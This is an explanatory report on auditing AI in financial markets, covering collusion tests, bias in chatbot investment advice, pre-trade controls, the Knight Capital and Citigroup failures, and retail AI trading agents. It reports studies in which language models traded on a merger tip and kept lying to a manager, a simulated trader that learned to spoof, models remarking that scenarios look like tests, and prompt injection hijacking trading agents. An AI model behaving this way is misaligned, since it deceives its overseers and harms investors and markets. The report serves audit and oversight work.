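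The auditor can run a firm's model against copies of itself in a simulated market with known competitive and cartel profits, calculate Δ, and then force one copy to deviate from the strategy the copies have settled on. Both steps are necessary because the auditor can't tell from a high Δ alone what sustains it, and the forced deviation alone would miss models that compete less aggressively because of a learning flaw, since they don't retaliate. A fuller test would put the models of two rival firms into the same simulator, but normally only a regulator could arrange that.

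### Trading on inside information

Insider dealing means trading on important information that isn't public, such as an unannounced merger. A language model that reads a firm's emails and also places its trades has much more opportunity to do this than a model that trades on prices alone.

In 2023 Apollo Research, a British AI-safety organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a simulated stock trader. *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (2024), a survey, reports the finding that under heavy pressure a model could trade on inside information for profit and invent an explanation to hide it. GPT-4 is now outdated, but the scenario is still in use.

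Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, tested seven language models with publicly downloadable weights, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, in an insider-trading scenario. The model manages a portfolio and receives a public recommendation to hold a stock and a private tip about a coming merger. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager, and then answers a direct question about whether it knew of the merger. The model is never told to use or hide the tip. The researchers varied the pressure on the model and the tone of its instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and ran each combination 100 times. Another language model judged the results.

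A single model traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. Three models working together, with one gathering information, one advising and one deciding, did so in 68.2%. The share of runs in which the deception continued after the manager's question rose from 31.0% with one model to 62.2% with three. Dividing these shares by the trading rates shows that a single model that had made the trade kept up the lie about 88% of the time, and a team about 91%. Teams were therefore much more likely to make the forbidden trade, but only slightly more likely to keep lying once they had made it.

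Instructions gave little protection. When the firm's survival was at stake, teams with ethical instructions still kept up the deception in 80% of runs.

These rates are weak evidence about the best current models, which are far more capable and have had different safety training. They also average over instructions that practically invited misconduct. The result about teams is more useful to an auditor. A model that passes the test alone may fail it as part of the system the firm runs, so the audit has to test the whole system.

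As a control, the auditor should also run the scenario without the tip, keeping everything else unchanged. This works like a matched-profile test, but varies information instead of a client's trait. Suppose the system buys the stock in 70 of 200 runs with the tip and 10 of 200 without it. The tip raised the purchase rate from 5% to 35%, and the true difference is probably between about 23 and 37 percentage points. If a system never makes the forbidden trade in 300 runs, its true rate in that scenario is probably below 1%. Model output sometimes includes remarks that a situation looks like a test, so the emails and files should be as realistic as possible. The auditor should also compare the model's stated reasons with the log of what it read, since a model that hides the tip from its manager may also hide it from an auditor.

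### Past data and surveillance alerts

A firm without a good simulator can replay past market data through its model and record the orders it would have placed. This is inexpensive and uses real data, but the recorded prices and rivals don't react to the model's orders. A replay therefore can't show whether manipulation would have been profitable or whether the model would retaliate against rivals, though it can still reveal suspicious sequences of orders.

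Replaying past trading days works better as a test for insider dealing. Suppose a model traded shortly before 200 merger announcements and was on the right side of the price move 125 times. Luck would give about 100, with a standard error of about 7, so the model had some foresight. That could come from good research using public information, so the auditor reruns the same days without the firm's confidential files. If the number falls to around 100, the foresight came from those files.

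Once a model is trading, the firm and the exchange rely on surveillance software that flags suspicious orders. Its main weakness is that misconduct is rare, so false alerts can outnumber real ones even when the error rate is low. The detector that Byrd chose for the trading experiments wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 honest order sequences from the simulated market, or about one in 14,000, and missed only one of nearly 17,000 spoofing sequences. But spoofing made up 3.2% of the sequences, and it is probably much rarer in a real market.

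If one in 100,000 order sequences is spoofing and the detector screens 100 million, it catches essentially all 1,000 spoofing sequences and flags about 7,100 honest ones, so about seven in eight alerts are false. At half an hour each, checking the alerts takes about 4,000 hours, or two analysts for a year. Performance on real data would almost certainly be worse. Every spoofing sequence in the simulation came from variations on one hand-written program, and whether a trader was placing or cancelling orders was almost enough to identify spoofing, whereas real dealers constantly cancel orders for honest reasons.

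A firm can reduce alerts by raising the threshold, but the software then misses more manipulation. To measure how much it misses, the auditor can insert known examples of spoofing into a copy of the data and count how many the software flags. Without this test, a clean surveillance record is weak evidence that no manipulation took place. Jane Street's defence relies partly on the exchange's surveillance reports, and their weight depends on what that surveillance could have detected.

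Regulators are also starting to use AI to monitor traders' exposures and communications, according to *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026). But if a model develops prohibited behavior by itself, there may be no incriminating messages to find.

### When no person chose the conduct

Much of the law on market abuse depends on intent. Spoofing requires an intent to cancel, and under guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the American ban, merely reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd infers that a firm whose model accidentally learned to spoof may not be breaking the law. According to Dou and colleagues, competition law has a similar gap because enforcers look for communication or a shared intention, and their learning algorithms had neither. Hall, a lawyer at the firm Davis Polk, raises the issue for securities fraud in *Hugging Face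 Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, after an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. Hall asks what could replace scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, if no person is behind a financial crime.

A seller who gets $106 instead of $108 loses the same $2 whether or not the buyers conspired. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and questions how there can be wrongdoing without intent. He has a fair point about the word, and some economists would not call the "artificial stupidity" result collusion either. Intent still matters when choosing a remedy, because a prison sentence doesn't fit an accident.

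The law could instead judge conduct by its effects, as the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation largely does. It treats trades and orders that give false or misleading signals about a price as manipulation without requiring proof of intent, though a trader can show legitimate reasons for them. This creates uncertainty for honest firms, since any large order moves the price and may mislead someone. Collusion is harder to judge this way, because each learner's orders are individually unremarkable and a court would need to know what competitive trading would have looked like. Simulators can supply that benchmark only for simplified markets.

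Another answer is to look for a guilty mind in the people who ran the model. Nobody at a firm intends what a model learns by accident, but anyone who leaves the model running after a test shows that it spoofs has chosen to let the spoofing continue. American courts generally accept recklessness as enough in civil securities fraud cases, so a firm that ignored such a result could be liable for fraud, even though the spoofing ban itself requires more than recklessness. The drawback is that a firm can protect itself by not testing, since there is then no test result to show that it knew about the spoofing.

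A duty to test would remove that advantage. Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require several independent detectors as a good-faith effort to prevent accidental violations. A firm that skipped the tests would be at fault, with no need to prove what it or its model intended. The tests would miss conduct that no detector recognises, so firms would still need order limits and kill switches to contain the damage. A duty to test is probably the most practical of these proposals for learned manipulation, because firms can produce the evidence it requires. It would do less about collusion, which may appear only when rival firms' models interact.

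## Correcting what an audit finds and keeping the audit valid

Suppose a broker's chatbot recommends portfolios, and the broker adds each client's sex from its records to every prompt. An audit finds that the chatbot advises women to hold 1.50 percentage points less in stock funds than men. Differences in what men and women write account for 0.96 points, and the model's reaction to the stated sex accounts for the other 0.54. Choukhmane and colleagues measured this split for GPT-5.2. Some remedies affect only one of the two parts.

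### Hiding the client's sex

The easiest remedy is to stop telling the model the client's sex. That removes the 0.54 points but leaves the 0.96, which comes from the words in the prompt. Women write more about debt and men more about stocks. Choukhmane and colleagues found that mentioning inflation or a recession in the prompt lowered the recommended stock share by about 2 points for simulated people with similar incomes and wealth. If men and women raise several such topics at different rates, their advice will differ even when nothing in the prompt reveals their sex.

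A filter would help a general-purpose chatbot even less, because only 17% of the survey prompts revealed the writer's sex. If the label matters as much in those prompts as it did in the experiment, it adds about 0.17 × 0.54 = 0.09 points to the gap, so a filter would cut the gap only from about 1.05 to 0.96.

A crude filter that deletes "mother" also removes the fact that a child depends on the client's money, so the filter should replace the word with "parent". The firm should keep clients' sex in its records so that the next auditor can compare the advice given to men and women. Removing information can also shift advice in unexpected ways. When Baeckström and Matkovskyy took the human adviser's personal details out of their prompts, Gemini stopped copying the adviser's own preference for stocks, but its advice became even more cautious. A retest should therefore check the average recommendation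 as well as the gap between groups.

### Asking for fuller information

Asking for missing facts about a client could shrink both parts of the gap, because the model would have less to infer. The best evidence comes from Foltyn and Olsson, who found that more information about the investor narrowed the gap without closing it. Mahajan reports a much larger effect from adding the client's district, but that comparison is unsound for another reason: the profiles with districts covered only young clients, while the others went up to age 70.

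The structured prompt that improved GPT-5.2's advice after a job loss lists the client's finances, states the economic assumptions and asks for professional advice in the client's best interest. It also made the model rely less on round numbers. When Choukhmane and colleagues added only the finances to people's own prompts, the recommended stock share over a lifetime and the recommended spending cuts barely changed. The wording of the task therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, and a form that only collects numbers may improve the advice little. These tests measured spending, saving and rebalancing, but not the gap between men and women.

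Collecting more information takes clients' time and reduces their privacy, and some will give up halfway. The broker also shouldn't expect the gap between men and women to reach zero, since part of it may come from sound advice to people with more debt. The fair comparison is between men and women with the same debts, savings and risk tolerance.

### Fixing the portfolio by rule, or limiting the model

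The broker could use the language model only to collect the client's answers and explain the result, and use a fixed formula to choose the portfolio. Identical answers would then always produce the same portfolio, which would remove the 0.54 points. This would also remove most of the 0.96 points, unless the answers to the formula's questions reflect the same differences.

The American company Candidly, whose chatbot Cait gives guidance on debt and workplace benefits, uses fixed calculations in this way. Levine (2026), the company's chief product officer, argues in *Engineering Fairness* that this lets staff replay and explain any session. The company's own test did not measure whether the design narrows a gap in portfolios.

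Errors can still enter when the model turns a client's words into the formula's inputs. Choukhmane and colleagues saw a related problem when they had a model convert the same written advice into numbers five times. The stock share typically had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, against 6.5 when they repeated the whole process. Clients should therefore confirm the numbers before the formula runs. The explanation needs testing too, because a model could give two clients the same portfolio but discourage only one from buying it. The main drawback of a formula is that it can't account for facts its inputs don't cover.

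A compromise is to let the model adjust the formula's portfolio within a limit. If it can move the stock share by at most 2 percentage points either way, matched clients cannot end up more than 4 points apart. Instructing a model to be fair is less reliable. On average, such an instruction did little to reduce language models' preference for famous companies.

Human advisers seem to respond much better to being told about their bias. In *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026) found that advisers at four Italian pension funds were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend a stock-heavy option to a woman than to an otherwise identical man. The researchers told half of them that a pilot study had found this bias. In the next recommendation, the gap disappeared among those advisers but persisted among the rest.

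After they told everyone, the gap in real clients' choices over the next five months was about 60% smaller than in the five months before, and no such drop had occurred in earlier years. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because no uninformed group remained for comparison, and five months is too short to show that the effect lasts. The advisers also earned fixed fees, so the warning might have less effect where commissions drive the bias. Still, the warning costs almost nothing and is worth trying for a broker whose staff review a chatbot's advice.

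### Rewriting the questionnaire and helping clients ask

A fixed formula still depends on its questionnaire, so the broker should rewrite or drop any question that the audit flags. The Chinese robo-adviser trial showed that even the order of the answers matters, but it didn't test whether rewriting a question narrows a gap between men and women.

The broker faces an awkward choice about whether to ask existing clients the new questions. If it does, some will have to change portfolios, which can mean trading costs and tax. If it doesn't, two people with the same finances may hold different portfolios because they joined in different years.

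Better questions from clients would directly affect the 0.96 points, and MIT Sloan (2026) suggests that people may need guidance on how to ask them. *Closing the Investment Gap* (Maowad, 2025) is the nearest thing to a test of such guidance. Its participants decided how to invest a real $100 lottery prize for a year, and information about exchange-traded funds raised the share they put into one by 17.8 percentage points. The effect was larger among women and closed most of the gender gap. But participants were choosing for themselves, so the study shows that information changes what people buy, without testing whether it changes what they ask a chatbot. Guidance can also become marketing, since a broker that explains only its own fund would probably sell more of it.

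For the broker in the example, the best plan is probably to ask every client the same short set of questions, let a tested formula set the portfolio, and leave sex out of the prompt. A general-purpose chatbot has no such formula, so it would be better for its developer to have it ask follow-up questions before recommending anything.

### When an audit goes out of date

An audit covers one version of a model, one list of products and one set of clients, and any of these can change without the others.

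A firm cannot assume that a replacement model will behave like the old one, because the Bond University audit found large differences between three models of the same generation. A new model doesn't always change the advice, though. When Choukhmane and colleagues reran their simulation with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the main patterns in saving and investing were much the same.

New products change what the model can choose, so an audit that found no conflict of interest last year does not cover a fund the firm launched last month.

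Changes in the mix of clients can invalidate an audit and are the easiest to miss. Suppose the gap between groups is 3 points among clients who send one-line questions and zero among those who write in detail. If an advertising campaign raises the share of clients who send one-line questions from 20% to 60%, the average gap rises from 0.6 to 1.8 points even though the model hasn't changed.

A reasonable schedule would look like this:

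| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Before any change to the model, its instructions or the formula | Matched profiles |
| Before adding a fund or changing a fee | A rerun with the firm's income removed |
| Weekly, if another company runs the model | The same 50 prompts, compared with the previous week's answers |
| Quarterly | Who the clients are and what they ask |
| Yearly | The full audit, including client records |

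The weekly check is only an alarm, because 50 prompts can reliably detect only shifts of about 4 points or more in the average stock share when the standard deviation is 10 points. The matched-profile tests need new profiles each time, because developers can end up adjusting a model until it passes a test they know.

Retesting after a remedy takes more work than the original audit. If fuller information halves a gap of 1.8 points, the auditor needs four times as many pairs, about 968, to detect the remaining 0.9 points.

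### A rule for holding back a release

Candidly runs its bias test at every model update and, Levine reports, halts the release if a discrepancy appears. The principle is sound, but its effect depends on what counts as a discrepancy. If only a statistically significant gap stops a release, a small test will often miss a real one. With 30 pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, a model with a true gap of 2 points would pass about four times in five.

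It is safer to make the firm show that the gap is small. The firm sets a tolerance in advance, say 2 points, and releases the model only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. A model with a true gap of 2 points then passes only about one time in forty, whatever the size of the test. To give a model with no gap an 80% chance of passing, the firm needs

n = ((1.96 + 1.28) × 10 / 2)² ≈ 263 pairs

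If a model's true gap is 1 point, the test needs about 784 pairs for the same chance. Running too small a test now delays a firm's own release, so the firm has a reason to run a large enough one.

Setting the tolerance requires a judgement about harm. For example, a 2-point gap costs about 3% of a lump sum over 40 years. The rule also needs an exception for when the current model has a larger gap than its replacement, because holding back the replacement would keep the worse model in service. A named person should sign off on any exception and set a date for the next test.

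### What the report must contain

Another auditor should be able to repeat the work without telephoning the first one. The report needs:

- the fairness standard, the tolerance and the planned analysis, with the date on which the auditor fixed them;
- the exact model version, test dates, settings, standing instructions and access route;
- every prompt, word for word, and how the auditor chose the profiles;
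- every raw answer, including refusals, and the rules for turning answers into numbers;
- all the results, including null ones, with confidence intervals and minimum detectable effects;
- for client records, what was missing and how the auditor inferred anyone's sex or ethnicity;
- who paid, what the firm withheld, and who could edit the report;
- the remedies, the retest results and the changes that would make the audit out of date.

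*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, the Bond audit, is a good example of how to report the technical items. It lists the model names, both collection dates and the settings that control randomness, and reports that the researchers used no standing instructions. It also reports that their program read only the first 11 characters of each answer, which was enough to identify the portfolio.

The raw answers matter most in the long run, because nobody can query a model again after the AI company retires it. Real clients' prompts are private, so a firm can publish the invented prompts and show the real ones to other auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

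### Independence and access

Firms that publish clean results have usually tested themselves, since outsiders seldom have the same access.

Candidly's test shows the strengths and limits of this arrangement. The company ran full sessions between Cait and 798 invented people, and found no significant difference by race or sex in session length, which was about 18 turns, or in how often Cait used its financial tools. Sessions with people of low financial literacy were 9% longer, so the test was probably sensitive enough to detect a difference of that size between men and women. But neither measure captures the advice itself, which can differ between sessions of the same length. Levine does call the findings "narrow and specific", but an outsider would probably have compared the recommendations.

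The firm also decides whether to publish its audit. If ten of twenty firms find a gap and only the other ten publish, the public sees only audits with no gap.

Splitting the work between an outsider and the firm preserves most of the access. The outsider writes the plan, draws the profiles and has the right to publish, while the firm runs the queries and hands over its logs. The outsider then compares 60 randomly chosen answers with the original logs. If the firm had altered 5% of the answers, this check would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. It would not reveal whether the firm had given the outsider a different model from the one its clients use, so the outsider should also send some of the prompts as an ordinary customer.

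### Published frameworks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. An industry consortium led by MAS turned them into methods and open-source software called Veritas. According to Mondo Visione, the 2022 fairness method helps a firm define its own fairness objective, identify the personal attributes involved and find unintended bias. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* describes a later version that improved this method and added methods for the other three principles. The first applications were credit scoring and customer marketing (Gradient Institute's *Monetary Authority of Singapore announces success of Veritas Initiative phase 1*), so an investment adviser would have to adapt the methods. Because a firm sets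 its own objective, it can choose one that its model already meets unless it commits to the objective before testing.

On October 7, 2026, MAS issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, though firms may scale their efforts to the risk (Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026)). The expectations on oversight take effect in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft guidelines listed fairness, testing, monitoring and change management among those controls. Firms also remain accountable for AI that other companies supply (CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026)), so a bank that licenses a robo-adviser's algorithm can't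 refuse an audit on the grounds that the supplier is responsible.

American bank regulators have moved more cautiously. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced guidance from 2011. It mainly addresses banks with over $30 billion in assets and covers how they develop, validate, monitor and track models. It sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It could therefore cover a large bank's formula-based robo-adviser but not its chatbot, whose answers are much harder to predict. American Banker concludes that bankers must work out many of their concerns about AI for themselves.

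Consumer Reports' *Fairness and Nondiscrimination* is the closest match to the tests in an advice audit, but the consumer group has no power to enforce it. It calls for matched personas with the same finances, statistical tests, checks for unequal encouragement or warnings, regular impact assessments and published key findings. It also calls for tamper-resistant records of the inputs, model version, reasoning and output behind each decision. Its main weakness is that it relies on statistical significance, so a firm can pass by testing too few people to detect a disparity. Adding a tolerance and a minimum detectable effect would fix that.

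Consumer Reports also argues that a firm that doesn't test cannot know whether it discriminates, and so cannot claim that any discrimination is unintentional. But it acknowledges that a firm that finds a proxy for a protected characteristic and leaves it in place has created evidence against itself. As with spoofing, a firm can avoid creating such evidence by not testing.

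## Limits on trading models and how they are enforced

Firms can often avoid testing their advice for bias, but they must check every order they send to an exchange. Even a well-tested trading model can fail if someone installs it incorrectly or enters a number in the wrong field, so regulators also require limits on the orders it sends. These limits are the same whether the orders come from a ten-line formula or a large language model.

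### The path of one order

A fund that isn't a member of an exchange sends its trading model's orders through a broker that is. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, requires the broker to check each order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, when some brokers were letting fast-trading customers use their exchange connections with no checks. The broker must keep the checks under its own direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for customers who are brokers themselves.

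The EU's counterpart is RTS 6, a 2017 technical standard that lists what firms trading by algorithm must do. The UK kept it after leaving the EU.

Before a new algorithm trades, RTS 6 requires the firm to test it separately from live trading and confirm that it works with the exchange's systems. The firm must then launch it with preset limits on the number of securities, the amount traded and the trading venues. After any significant change, the firm must test it again. Once a year, the firm must also stress-test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months.

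American rules are less specific about software. The Market Access Rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of sending orders, and FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every broker to supervise its business under written procedures. FINRA's 2015 guidance on algorithmic trading recommends specific practices, such as testing code, recording changes and involving compliance staff early. People who design trading algorithms or change them significantly must also qualify and register as securities traders.

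Once the model is live, automatic pre-trade controls check each order and can block it before it reaches the market. The limits in this table are invented, because each firm sets its own.

| Pre-trade control | Example limit | What it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 5% of the last price | An order at $500 that should have been $50 |
| Size | $1 million per order | An order for 500,000 shares instead of 5,000 |
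| Repetition | 100 orders a minute from one strategy | A program stuck in a loop |
| Credit | $10 million a day for this fund | Any order that would take the fund past $10 million |

If the fund has already bought $9.8 million of shares today, the credit check rejects its otherwise valid $250,000 order. RTS 6 requires a firm to count each order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order. A firm that waited for trades to complete could send fifty orders before the first one counted.

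Tight limits can block legitimate orders. If a share falls 8% on bad news, a 5% price limit based on an old price rejects sell orders at the new price just when clients most want to sell. Firms therefore vary the limits by security and let staff override some of them. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss, while a hard block stops the order until someone else approves it. An auditor should ask which limits are hard, who can raise them, and how often anyone did so last year.

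RTS 6 requires the trader in charge and independent risk staff to monitor the model while it trades, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The American rule requires surveillance staff to receive immediate reports of completed trades.

RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill switch that can cancel all their open orders on every exchange at once if the alerts point to a serious fault. The switch can't reverse completed trades. Suppose a model has bought $50 million of shares and is halfway through selling index futures to offset the risk. Pressing the switch leaves the firm with $25 million of unprotected shares, so the person in charge may hesitate. Firms should decide in advance who can press it, and that person should not have to explain the decision to the trader first.

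The last control is a yearly review. In the US, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In the EU, risk staff write a report on the firm's algorithms and controls, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve.

In an August 2025 review, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how well firms that trade with their own money control their algorithms. It found good practice, but also self-assessments that lacked depth and compliance staff without the technical knowledge to challenge the algorithms' developers. A firm with these weaknesses can pass its yearly self-assessment without anyone having tried to break its controls.

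An auditor can test a trading model's limits in a copy of the live system by sending orders at ten times the market price, exact duplicates, and a long series of small orders that together exceed the credit limit. The auditor then triggers an alert without warning staff and times how long they take to reach the kill switch.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American wholesaler, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In its 2013 order against the firm, the SEC traced the loss to a piece of old software.

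Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to the market until it had filled the original. The router still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers so that it could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. A technician missed the eighth server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders had already been filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into more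 than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Those trades covered 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each, so a size limit on single orders would have let nearly all of them through. Knight had a $2 million limit on total exposure in the account that collected the unwanted positions, but had not connected it to the router. After 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, an average of $2.5 million a second. A connected limit would have stopped the router in roughly one second.

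Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Once trading went wrong, staff tried to repair the live system and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so an alert within five seconds and a decision to shut down within the next two minutes would have limited them to around $21 million.

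Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule. The SEC also faulted the chief executive's yearly certification for not stating that the firm's controls met the rule.

### Citigroup's basket order, 2022

Citigroup's failure began on May 2, 2022, when a trader in London meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

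According to the FCA's 2024 findings, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of a mistaken $444 billion sell order. The other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell, went to an algorithm designed to sell it in slices over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Several share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes, and Stockholm's was down about 8% at its lowest.

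The trader had seen a pop-up containing 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. The FCA concluded that the firm lacked a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. Almost any limit on the basket's total value would have stopped the order, even one set at a hundred times the intended value. Real-time monitoring did not compensate for the missing block because the staff responsible were too slow to escalate the alerts.

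| Control | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and installation | A second check of the eighth server would have prevented the fault | Would not have helped with a typing error |
| Limit on one order | Would have missed trades of about 100 shares | A hard block on the basket's value would have stopped it |
| Limit on total exposure | Would have stopped the router in about a second | Would have stopped an order of this size |
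| Live monitoring | Staff did not act on 97 emails | Staff escalated alerts too slowly |
| Kill switch | Would have cut the loss to minutes' worth | The trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of sales |

A limit on total exposure is the only control that would have worked in both cases, and it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the cause. An auditor with time to test only one control thoroughly should test this limit.

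Citigroup paid a total of £61.6 million to the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks. This was more than the $48 million it lost on the trades, whereas Knight's penalty was under 3% of its loss. The size of the fine matters little when a fault hurts the firm itself, since Knight's loss nearly destroyed the company and it merged with a rival the next year. Fines matter more when the fault harms others, as in the 2022 drop, when people who sold shares got worse prices and received none of the £61.6 million.

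The crash also led ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, to have national regulators jointly examine firms' pre-trade controls. It has since issued a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading that gives those regulators common expectations. The briefing does not bind firms, so their legal duties are still those in RTS 6.

### Agents that trade for ordinary customers

Knight and Citigroup wrote or chose their own software. In 2026 American brokers began to let customers bring theirs.

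On May 27, Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents. Ana, the beginner with $20,000, could connect Claude or ChatGPT to her brokerage account and tell it to build a portfolio or to buy a share each time the price falls 2%. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model operate other software.

Robinhood's main safeguard for AI trading agents is a separate account. If a customer moves $2,000 into it, the agent can trade only with that money. The customer gets a notification after each trade, can follow the agent's activity in the app, and can disconnect it with one tap. However, Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once the AI company receives those data, its terms govern them.

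Ana can review trades before they go through, or tell the agent not to ask. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the functions that an agent can call, including one that simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate one that places the order. A careful agent will simulate an order before placing it. An agent that skips the warnings is like the Citigroup trader who dismissed the pop-up. The broker's own checks under the Market Access Rule apply whether or not the agent simulates the order first.

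A separate account limits how much Ana can lose but not how quickly. If the agent bought and sold the whole $2,000 once a day in shares with a spread of 0.1%, the spread would take about 22% of the account in a year (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰), even if its forecasts neither made nor lost money. Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day, with a spending limit that customers can set. The launch announcement describes no similar limit on trading losses or the number of trades.

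At first an agent could only buy shares and sell those it held. Finder, a consumer-finance site, reports that Robinhood has since added options and crypto, as well as its own in-app agent. Customers signed up quickly, opening more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, but that is equal to only about 0.25% of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers.

Public, a smaller American broker, built its agents into its own platform. They began rolling out on March 31, according to Dharap (2026), in *Public Introduces AI Agents for Automated Portfolio Management*. The customer types a plan in plain English, and the system prompts the customer to clarify anything unclear, then turns the plan into confirmation screens. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the customer confirms once, and the agent then trades without prior notice. The agent uses the customer's ordinary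 account, so there is no separate balance to limit losses, although the customer can pause, stop or edit it at any time.

| | Robinhood, outside agents | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the agent | An AI company the customer chooses | Public |
| Money it can trade | Only the separate account | The customer's ordinary account |
| Approval | Each trade, unless the customer opts out | Once, when the agent starts |
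| How to stop it | Disconnect it | Pause, edit or end it |

Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees testing the firm's in-app agent before release, switching the agent off prevents new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. RTS 6 requires a trading firm's kill switch to cancel those orders too. The agreement also allows an automated task to run as often as once a minute, and the setting that makes the agent ask for approval might not work during the test. The terms for the public version may differ.

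### Who carries the loss

Both firms' terms put the risk on the customer. Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and its customers assume all the risk of the orders their agents place. Public's customers are solely responsible for checking their instructions and for deciding whether a strategy suits them. They also agree to cover Public's losses and legal costs from claims arising from their use of the service. For most other claims, Public caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous year. Finder found that the terms of Webull and SoFi, two other brokers, also put the risk on the customer.

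These terms are based on the idea that the customer makes the decisions. Public's help page *Agents* describes agents as carrying out plans that customers create, without recommending trades. That matters because a broker owes more to a customer it advises than to one who chooses alone. The idea fits an instruction such as "buy $100 of this fund every Monday". It fits much less well when the agent picks the investments, as in one of Robinhood's sample requests, for a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". Ana could not name the companies in that portfolio before the agent bought them.

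Public also earns more when customers trade more. Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025) reports that almost half of the conversations with Public's earlier research assistant led to a transaction within 24 hours, and that the company hoped its new AI features would bring more users and trades. A test that withheld the feature from a random group, as with app prompts, would show whether customers benefit, but neither broker has published one.

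### What FINRA and the SEC have said about agents

FINRA (2025) gave generative AI a separate section in its annual oversight report for the first time. A month later, Ruppert, who runs FINRA's regulatory operations, expanded in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* on what FINRA had seen of agents at the firms it oversees. Ruppert warned that an agent may act without approval or beyond what its user meant to allow, and that its chain of steps may be too complicated to trace afterwards. A badly designed reward may also lead it to harm investors or markets, as happened with the simulated trader that learned to spoof. Ruppert added no new requirements and reminded firms that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology-neutral and already apply.

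FINRA went further in its next report, published on December 7, 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, a quarter of member firms report using generative AI, double the share a year earlier. FINRA's suggestions for how firms control agents include narrow access, detailed logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. These suggestions are not binding, and brokers are selling customers the access that FINRA suggests withholding.

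The same report describes criminals who use stolen logins to buy small-company shares in other people's accounts and push up the price. Criminals could do the same by hijacking trading agents. An agent that reads news and social media may come across text written to look like an instruction from its user (known as prompt injection) and buy whatever the text names. A $2,000 cap limits each victim's loss, but a criminal who hijacked thousands of agents at once could still move the price of a thinly traded share.

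Agents might also buy the same stock with no criminal involved. If each of the 70,000 accounts held $1,000 and a tenth of the agents responded to the same news story by spending it all on one stock, they would place $7 million of orders. That would not noticeably move Apple's share price. But if the company's shares traded only $2 million a day, the price would jump, and customers whose agents bought last would pay the most.

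Eight House Democrats, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, raised this and other risks with the SEC in June (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). In a letter to SEC chair Paul Atkins, they asked 13 questions and requested answers by July 31 (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Several questions concern what the SEC did before the launches, including whether it consulted the brokers or gave any formal approval. Others concern whether it has required limits on funding, positions or order sizes, and whether it has studied herding, false information and prompt injection.

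The lawmakers asked whether a broker keeps all its usual duties when a customer uses an outside agent, when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether Congress needs to change the law. They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues behind its withdrawn 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest.

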